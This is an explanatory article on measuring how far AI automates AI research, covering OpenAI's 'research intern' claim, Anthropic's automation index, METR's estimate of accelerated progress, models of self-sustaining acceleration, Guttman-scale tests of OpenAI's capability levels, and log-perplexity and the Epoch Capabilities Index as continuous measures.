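OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had reached its goal, set the previous fall, of having an automated research intern. It based this claim on its own measurements. The intern can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher that advances deep learning and AI safety under human supervision. Unlike the intern, which is given its tasks, the researcher would presumably have to work out some of its own, though OpenAI hasn't specified how many.

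The original goal may have been more ambitious. Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, an earlier article in MIT Technology Review, reportedly described OpenAI's planned intern as able to do tasks of a few days independently. "Independently" may have been the reporter's word and not OpenAI's, but it matters because, by OpenAI's later estimate for October, its agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. The claim about tasks of "a few days" is therefore plausible only if people may help along the way.

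OpenAI's announcement also lacks much of what would make the claim testable, including a fixed list of tasks, a success rate that an intern must reach, and an outside judge.

### How much of the work AI does

Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

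These figures measure activity, not results, and agents may be idle for much of the time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, by August, the agents Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the reported hours include this waiting, six hours of agent time contain about 1.2 hours of work. OpenAI doesn't say whether its figure includes waiting time.

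The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Some increase was likely anyway, because the company's computing power grew significantly over the same period. OpenAI's researchers now ask colleagues for less help, which is a better sign that agents are replacing human effort. Several teams that held office hours for people with failing experiments saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them.

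OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a list of research activities developed by Epoch AI, which has six phases:

| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training, evaluations and hardware |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work |
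| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

In January, most of the text the agents produced was code for research and infrastructure. By August they were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text. The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a one-line decision to drop a project can matter more than 100,000 lines of code. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence that agents don't do this work.

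OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could have been a one-word reply or a correction that saved the task, so the figure doesn't measure how much people contributed. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rates may not apply to the tasks they keep.

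Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades tasks by who does most of the work, using another Epoch AI tool, a scale of "automation levels" from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, an AI system at AL3 does large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

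Anthropic applied the scale by examining internal work records, including Slack messages. It found that the share of its AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas it measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic acknowledged that its own models did the rating. A model that misses a mistake while doing a task might also miss it while grading the task, and work records may not mention every time a person stepped in. The rise also doesn't mean that Claude contributes 26 times as much as before, because the line between AL3 and AL4 is sharp. If many kinds of task were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across.

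Anthropic could check the ratings by having people grade a random sample of tasks without knowing the month or the model's grade. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access similar to that of its employees. These evaluators would be well placed to do the grading. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, warned that public evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

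Even so, there is good evidence that AI is doing more of the work. The two companies measured different things, and both found large increases within months. Flaws in their methods make the size of these increases uncertain but probably don't explain them entirely.

### Whether AI supplies the ideas

AI systems have become much better at repeating other people's research. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Reproducing a result requires engineering skill but no new idea, so developers have also submitted AI-written papers to scientific reviewers.

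In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system for blind review at a workshop of the ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The same year, Intology reported that its Zochi system had a paper accepted at the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

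*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that acceptances like these are weak evidence. When NeurIPS, another major AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. Sakana's result is more informative than most because it includes the two papers that were not accepted, but getting a paper into a workshop is a modest test of originality.

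Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent a central research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then had researchers who had worked on the original papers review what the agent wrote. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built to handle.

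Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments. The reviewers scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Their first hypotheses were good enough that the original authors recognized some of their own early approaches among them. But the agents rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. In the second project, the agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, an inference that Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap".

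AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unused. So their main weakness was recovering from failed ideas, which studies of research proposals don't test.

A second run on the detector question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, failed in similar ways. Unlike the first run, it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. It also found a real dataset, which was an improvement.

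The study covered only two papers, and its reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research. Developers have released stronger models since. The rejections are still fairly convincing for the models tested, because both papers had basic faults that don't depend on the reviewers' taste.

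They don't contradict OpenAI's claim about its intern, which covers well-defined tasks that a person directs. These agents had to handle an open-ended question on their own, and an intern could fail that test and still be very useful.

AI progress also may not depend much on the kind of originality that conferences reward. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents reportedly beat human experts at goals that a program can score, such as training a small language model faster. If developers can break much of their research into goals like these, agents could improve AI considerably without learning to choose good questions. Some of the improvements might come from new ideas, but a better score doesn't show whether the method was already known.

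More recent evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests that people still supply the most important ideas. METR spent 11 weeks there and published its findings on November 5. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The available data therefore support the claim that AI can propose reasonable hypotheses and improve measurable results, but not that it supplies the main ideas in AI research.

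### Whether research is going faster

METR's investigation is the best public evidence on the speed of AI progress. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw training data, staffing figures and scores for unreleased models.

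Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) give several estimates, which depend heavily on which models the analysis includes:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
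| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also warns that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may overstate real improvement, and that progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

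Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

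Outsiders can't check that guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that publishing the causes would help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but because of the redactions the public has to rely on METR's judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work.

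Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal Slack polls in which users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight. METR (2026) had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size and framing, among other problems. Even if the estimates were accurate, they would be weak evidence of how much AI speeds up the company as a whole. If AI made half of a project's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the project would go only 1.8 times as fast.

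As recently as September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document describing the model's tests, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The estimates are too imprecise to show that research suddenly got faster in the six weeks between that figure and METR's 1.9, and METR also had data from newer models.

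A doubling in the pace of progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

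The answer depends partly on how to read the policy. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. That falls short if AI has to produce the whole doubling, but the total of 1.9 comes close if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling. On either reading, the uncertainty in METR's estimate is larger than the distance to the threshold. Research at Anthropic has probably sped up and AI has probably helped, but the size of AI's contribution is uncertain.

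### Whether faster research would keep accelerating

Research can speed up once and then continue at the new rate. Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would go on accelerating by itself, with no additional researchers or computing power. Their basic model is about algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. Acceleration sustains itself when

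$$a + b \times c > 1$$

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

- *a* is the direct effect of current efficiency on the rate of new improvements. It is low if the easy improvements are already gone.
- *b* is the effect of AI capabilities on the rate of new improvements.
- *c* is the effect of efficiency on AI capabilities.

Suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.4. Then *a* + *bc* is 0.9, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by only 0.9%, and percentage growth gradually slows. If better agents raise *b* to 2, the sum becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up. A company could therefore automate much of its research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, if the difficulty of finding new improvements rose fast enough.

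Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual effect at about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% per point and fourfold at 15%. The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be as unreliable as the staff surveys that METR criticized. It also predates METR's findings at Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. Their result is therefore weak evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration in late 2026, and even weaker evidence against one in 2027.

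Even if the total rises above one, it may not stay there. Shortages of computing power, data or human judgment could each reduce *b*. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed at judgment, so people could become the bottleneck as agents take over the rest of the work. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion.

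The acceleration could also be narrow: AI might rapidly get better at the optimization problems in AI research but not at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish without revealing much, including the share of technical advances that AI produced. That share would be much better evidence of whether AI produces the ideas than hours of agent time or the share of tasks that Claude "leads", as long as someone outside the company decided what counted as an advance.

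## Testing whether the stages come in a fixed order

If OpenAI's five levels come in a fixed order, a system at Level 4 can also do everything that Levels 1 to 3 require. Anyone told that a system is an "innovator" (Level 4) could then infer that it can also work for days on a user's behalf. A system can pass or fail each of the five levels, which gives 32 possible combinations. A fixed order allows only six of them: passing no levels, only the first, the first two, and so on up to all five. If the order holds, the other 26 should be rare or absent.

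This is separate from the historical claim that AI reached the levels in that order, and from Altman's causal claim that each level enables the next. The historical claim is false for AI as a whole, because AlphaFold was aiding discovery before ChatGPT existed.

### Manheim's objection and the best reply

David Manheim, who researches AI policy and risk, argued in 2024 that OpenAI's levels are distinct applications or outcomes rather than levels, and that OpenAI had no good reason to expect them in that order. Many people act reliably for others without being able to solve problems at a doctoral level, and grocery stores and taxi companies run well without employing anyone with a doctorate. Manheim therefore thought a future model might be able to innovate before it could work independently for days, or do the work of an organization without being able to innovate.

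The human examples count against the doctorate wording of Level 2 but not against a looser one, since shop workers can hold a conversation and solve everyday problems. His point about innovation has held up better. By July 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, while the best agent tested on the Remote Labor Index still failed most of the index's projects.

The best reply to Manheim is that having an idea is a small part of a serious discovery. Someone has to work out what the idea implies, test it, notice when it fails and try something else, which takes both reasoning and the ability to carry out long tasks. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on unpublished research questions started with reasonable hypotheses but abandoned promising ones after testing them poorly. Better execution might have turned one of those hypotheses into a result.

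*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) gives this reply some theoretical support. It sorts the abilities of language models into three layers, with those in the top layer coordinating the ones below over long courses of action. The sorting is based partly on which abilities support others and partly on the order in which people develop them. But the paper explicitly doesn't claim that language models develop through fixed human stages, and notes that even human development overlaps and varies between subjects.

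The reply is convincing for a system that makes a discovery by itself. It is much less convincing for OpenAI's "aid in invention", because people can do the steps that the system can't, as they did when they chose and tested Co-Scientist's leukemia drugs. It also doesn't show that a discoverer has to be dependable, since an unreliable system can still settle open math problems if a computer rejects its failed attempts. Reasoning and some capacity for long work probably have to come before independent discovery, but dependable work doesn't.

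### Guttman scaling

The standard test for a cumulative scale comes from the social scientist Louis Guttman, who developed it in the 1940s. Suppose a test has one question each on addition, subtraction and multiplication. If the skills are perfectly cumulative, a pupil who gets two questions right must have got addition and subtraction right, so the total score is enough to reproduce every answer. Real data contain exceptions, and the coefficient of reproducibility measures how many:

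$$\text{reproducibility} = 1 - \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{all entries}}$$

An error is an entry that breaks the expected pattern. The customary minimum for the coefficient of reproducibility, the share of entries that are not errors, is 0.90. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) traces this minimum to Guttman's work of 1950.

Here is the test applied to four AI systems and the first four of OpenAI's levels. A 1 means the system meets the level's description.

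| System | Chat | Reason | Act | Aid invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT at launch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaFold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Astra's 1 for "act" depends on a lenient definition, like the one in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025). Under that definition, agents can carry out many steps with tools and work for hours or days, but they can't run long chains of steps reliably. Only AlphaFold then breaks the order. Changing its single 1 to a 0 would fix the pattern, so there is one error in 16 entries and the reproducibility is 0.94, which passes.

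Now suppose the systems stay the same but "act" is redefined as dependable work over several days, and Astra fails. Its row becomes 1101, which adds a second error and lowers the reproducibility to 0.875, too low to pass.

Under the stricter definition, a different order also fits better. If aiding invention is placed before acting, Astra's row becomes 1110, which fits the new order, and AlphaFold is again the only exception.

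| Meaning of "act" | OpenAI's order | Invention before action |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going for hours or days, sometimes failing | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Works dependably for several days | 0.875 | 0.94 |

So these four systems fit the order that Manheim thought possible at least as well as they fit OpenAI's, whichever definition is used.

The result also depends on how errors are counted. The figures above use the fewest changes that would make each row fit the order. Linacre describes another convention, which compares each row with the row expected for the same number of passes and counts the differences. AlphaFold passes one stage, so its expected row is 1000, and its actual row of 0001 has two errors. Under this convention, OpenAI's order scores 0.875 with the lenient definition and 0.75 with the strict one, and fails with both.

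Four hand-picked systems can't establish whether the stages come in a fixed order, because the result depends on which systems are picked. Replacing AlphaFold with GPT-4, for example, would make the lenient table fit perfectly. Chance can also produce a good fit. If coin flips filled in all 16 entries, the average reproducibility would be about 0.80 by the fewest-changes method, and about 8% of such tables would meet the 0.90 threshold. Goodman's *Simple Statistical Methods for Scalogram Analysis* provides tests of whether a coefficient is higher than unrelated answers would produce.

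A simpler check is to compare the score with what someone would get by guessing the most common answer to each question. CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a worked example with ten people and five questions, has a reproducibility of 0.90 against a guessing baseline of 0.60. In the lenient AI table, guessing gets 10 of the 16 entries right, or 0.625, so a score of 0.94 is less impressive than it sounds.

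The encyclopedia entry *Guttman Scale* describes researchers changing, dropping or adding questions until a questionnaire's total score reproduces over 90% of the answers. This is a sensible way to design a questionnaire, but testing OpenAI's levels this way would be circular, because a developer could get a passing score by loosening the definition of "act" or leaving out AlphaFold. To avoid this, a test would have to fix the definitions first and include every system that met a neutral rule, such as a minimum number of users. There seems to be no published test of this kind for OpenAI's levels.

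### One family of models or all of AI

A defender of OpenAI's order could exclude AlphaFold by limiting the levels to language models, which is fair if the developer states that limit. But a laboratory then couldn't use the order to decide whether to wait for good agents before using AI in research, because a specialized program may already do what the laboratory needs.

Within one family of models, a good fit to a Guttman scale is weak evidence that each stage builds on the one before. If each new model is at least as good as the last at everything, later models can do every task that earlier ones could, so any set of tasks will form a perfect scale. Chatting, reasoning and acting would fit, but so would writing a sonnet, identifying a bird from a photograph and filling in a tax return, even if none of those tasks helped with the others. Which task comes first depends on how high someone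 sets each pass mark.

Testing whether one ability depends on another requires an experiment. Researchers could give the same model the same open problems with limits of one hour, one day and one week of work, and measure how many fewer discoveries it makes with shorter limits. A large drop would support the reply to Manheim far better than a list of models in order of release date.

### Whether abilities rise together

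A fixed order would be more plausible if language models had one general ability that improved all the others, because each stage would just require more of it. There is good evidence that abilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

Some of that agreement comes from comparing very old models with new ones. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, would rank below Claude Opus 4.5 on almost any test, so rankings that include both models will tend to agree even if the benchmarks behind them measure unrelated abilities.

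Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum, called the first component, accounted for about half the variation. The benchmarks with the largest weights all counted positively toward it, so it works as a measure of general capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on the same pattern.

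A second, much weaker component was borderline statistically significant. It separated models good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, from models better at vision and very hard math. The five models at the agent end were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

This matters for the order of Levels 2 and 3. Suppose the reasoning stage requires a certain score in hard math and the agent stage a certain score in computer use. Depending on where those scores are set, an Anthropic model could reach the agent stage before the reasoning stage while an OpenAI model did the reverse, although both are language models. Those models are now old, and the difference between them was small compared with the general component. Still, the order seems to depend partly on what a developer chooses to work on.

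Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and the abilities improve together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, though Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent one. A developer in the contingent world could put off agents and work on discovery first.

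Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests that the general component may be getting weaker. Across 39 models and 14 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks with enough data was positively correlated. On four benchmarks of knowledge, math and coding, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, after reasoning models arrived.

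However, the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer warns is too few to confirm the change statistically. Models released close together also differ less in general ability, which tends to lower the figure even if nothing else has changed. In a firmer result, based on 19 models, the first component's share on five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77% after Krakauer removed the general improvement over time. So abilities rise together to some extent, and not only because newer models are better at everything.

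Which stage comes first also depends on how much of the ability each stage requires, so even a perfect general component wouldn't settle the order. Knowing which abilities are strong and which are weak helps with this. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems. The profiles were uneven but had broadly the same shape, so the systems differed mainly in their overall level. Language, general knowledge and social understanding were among the strongest abilities in most systems, and planning actions was among the weakest.

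This supports putting chatbots before agents, at least for current language models. If every model in a family is better at talking than at planning, each will probably become good at talking before it becomes good at acting. It doesn't help decide between OpenAI's order and Manheim's, because invention wasn't one of the eight abilities.

The order in which a system gains abilities can also affect safety. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes very knowledgeable about chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning. Anyone who assumes a fixed order may not check for such a gap.

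### Lessons from cars and military drones

Driving automation shows how easily people can misread a numbered scale. A car's level describes how much of the driving it does and under what conditions, not how well it drives. A Level 4 taxi that operates in only part of one city outranks a Level 2 car that helps its driver on almost any road. Companies can also skip levels. Waymo runs driverless taxis at Level 4 but has never sold a Level 3 car, which drives itself but may ask a person to take over.

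The US military had a worse experience with levels of autonomy. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended abandoning them. Many of the military's scales drew on early work for NASA by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who wanted a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing control at a given moment. Planners had turned this vocabulary into a roadmap in which each level was harder for a whole vehicle to reach than the one before.

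The board objected that a vehicle can be at more than one level at the same time. A drone might follow its route automatically while a person decides where to point its cameras, and the mix can change during a mission. The board also said that aiming for a level made developers concentrate on the machine and neglect the people working with it, which produced brittle designs that needed extra staff and adapted poorly to new missions. It recommended dividing the work between person and computer separately for each function and each phase of a mission.

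AI systems can straddle stages in a similar way. Agents have done days of software work under an expert's supervision while failing most freelance projects, so "Level 3" describes them fairly for some jobs but not others. A developer that treats Level 4 as the next target might also put its effort into impressive discoveries and neglect dependability. But the board criticized scales of autonomy, not capability, so its criticism applies only partly to these stages.

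Defenders of numbered scales can reply that the scales provide terms for describing systems, and that the mistake is to treat them as a roadmap. The board itself said that people had misread Sheridan's levels. Morris and colleagues, who modeled their scale on the driving levels, point out that even when fully self-driving cars are common, people will want cars with no automation for driving tests or for weather that makes the sensors fail. They also think a system with uneven abilities may warrant more autonomy on the tasks it does best.

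This defense works better for DeepMind's scale than for OpenAI's. DeepMind's performance levels are degrees of the same thing, so their order is true by definition. A system that reaches the 90th percentile on most tasks has also reached the 50th percentile on them. OpenAI's levels are different kinds of activity, so a developer that claims Level 4 needs separate evidence that its system meets Level 3.

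## Comparing stages with continuous scores and ability profiles

A stage label records only whether a system has passed a threshold. A model that narrowly misses the agent stage gets the same label as one that can barely use a web browser, and a model that improves for a year without reaching the next threshold appears not to have improved. A continuous score avoids both problems by placing every model on one numerical scale. An ability profile gives each model a separate score for each kind of ability, so it can also show where the model is weak.

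### Log-perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI developers to use perplexity to compare their models and set shared limits. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text that its developer kept out of the training data. A base model has finished its main training but not the later training that turns it into a product.

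The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 to the next four tokens in a line of code. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, which average 0.66. Most of the total comes from the third token, which had the lowest probability. If a better model gave that token a probability of 0.4, the average would fall to 0.48.

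Pachocki reported scores on code from OpenAI's internal codebase and linked them to abilities. The middle column of the table converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
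| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Major results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50–51% | More transformative abilities, which he can't yet name |

The model behind the original ChatGPT and a model that solves open mathematical problems are therefore only about ten percentage points apart on this measure.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation.

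Log-perplexity has some advantages over a stage. A computer can calculate it without a judge, and nobody has to decide which people to compare the model with. It also stays useful for longer than most benchmarks. Pachocki notes that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the benchmarks from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era, while developers can still compare the perplexity of old and new models on the same text.

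### Comparing log-perplexity across models

Pachocki concedes that developers use different test text and train on different mixtures of data. The choice of text matters because a developer could improve its score on code by training on more code, without making the model better at anything else. Pachocki says that predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data OpenAI trained them on.

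Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and a model averages 0.91 on them, for a total of 91. If a new model predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 97 longer tokens, the total is still 91 but the average rises to 0.94. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in which case the chart could be missing some progress after GPT-4. A 3% drop in the number of tokens would hide more than a year of improvement at the earlier rate.

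Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte instead. This divides the total by the amount of text rather than the number of tokens, so a passage predicted equally well gets the same score however the software splits it into tokens. Bits per byte doesn't solve the problem of different test text. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two developers use the same tokens, so these scores are directly comparable.

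This result could lead to a test of Pachocki's proposal. If base models with the same score have similar underlying abilities, Microsoft should be able to make MAI-2 Base about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol by giving it similar further training. A large remaining gap in capability would suggest that the score doesn't measure something important about the base model.

Log-perplexity has another problem even when every developer uses the same text. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy. Suppose a calculation has ten steps, each with one right and one wrong option. Model A gives the right option a probability of 55% at every step, so its log-perplexity is 0.60. Model B gives it 99% on nine steps and 40% on the other, so its log-perplexity is 0.10, which is much better because lower is better. If each model writes the option it rates more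 likely, A gets the whole calculation right and B makes a mistake.

The other problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable, such as a password or a programmer's arbitrary choice of name, so even a perfect model would score above zero. If that floor were 0.5, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the avoidable error, but an equal fall from 0.60 to 0.54 would remove 60%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. Without knowing where the floor is, it is hard to know how much any particular improvement matters.

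### Testing log-perplexity against history

Log-perplexity is not a good measure of progress through the stages, because it did not fall sharply as reasoning models and agents (Levels 2 and 3 of OpenAI's scale) arrived. As thezvi points out, the scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. During that period OpenAI released o1 and its first agents, and by METR's estimates the 50% time horizon of its models rose about a hundredfold.

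The main reason, which Pachocki lists among the measure's weaknesses, is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without reducing its perplexity. The same is true of a better harness, because it doesn't change the base model.

A defender could reply that GPT-4 already had the ability. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, which motivated the later work on reasoning models. So log-perplexity may measure what developers could eventually get out of a model, not what users can get now. This argument reasonably supports using the measure as an early warning, but only weakly supports using it in place of stages, since OpenAI took 18 months to get from GPT-4 to the preview of o1. It also makes the claim harder to test, because anyone can credit a new ability to an old base model after the fact.

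The measure also hasn't predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, commented that nobody had made such predictions. Pachocki agrees that the thresholds weren't clear in advance, and he found them by looking back at OpenAI's own models. But thezvi asks how much of the apparent link between scores and abilities exists only because everything about AI has been improving over time. Someone could use the same method to link each new ability to the price of the computers OpenAI used.

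OpenAI could answer this by giving the same further training to several base models with different scores, then testing them on the same open problems. If success began near 0.76 regardless of a model's age or design, the link would be much more convincing. Until then, a score of 0.76 is evidence of a strong base model, but someone still has to check the finished system's proofs to know whether it is an innovator.

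### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures finished models, so it includes the effects of reasoning and other later training. Epoch AI calculates it from the results of dozens of benchmarks. It can't simply average them, because developers test different models on different benchmarks and 60% on a hard one may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. It therefore estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, by finding the values that best fit this formula:

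$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.2, the formula predicts scores of 12% for a model at 140, 50% at 150, 88% at 160 and 98% at 170. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

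Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so a model at 150 isn't 20% more capable than one at 125.

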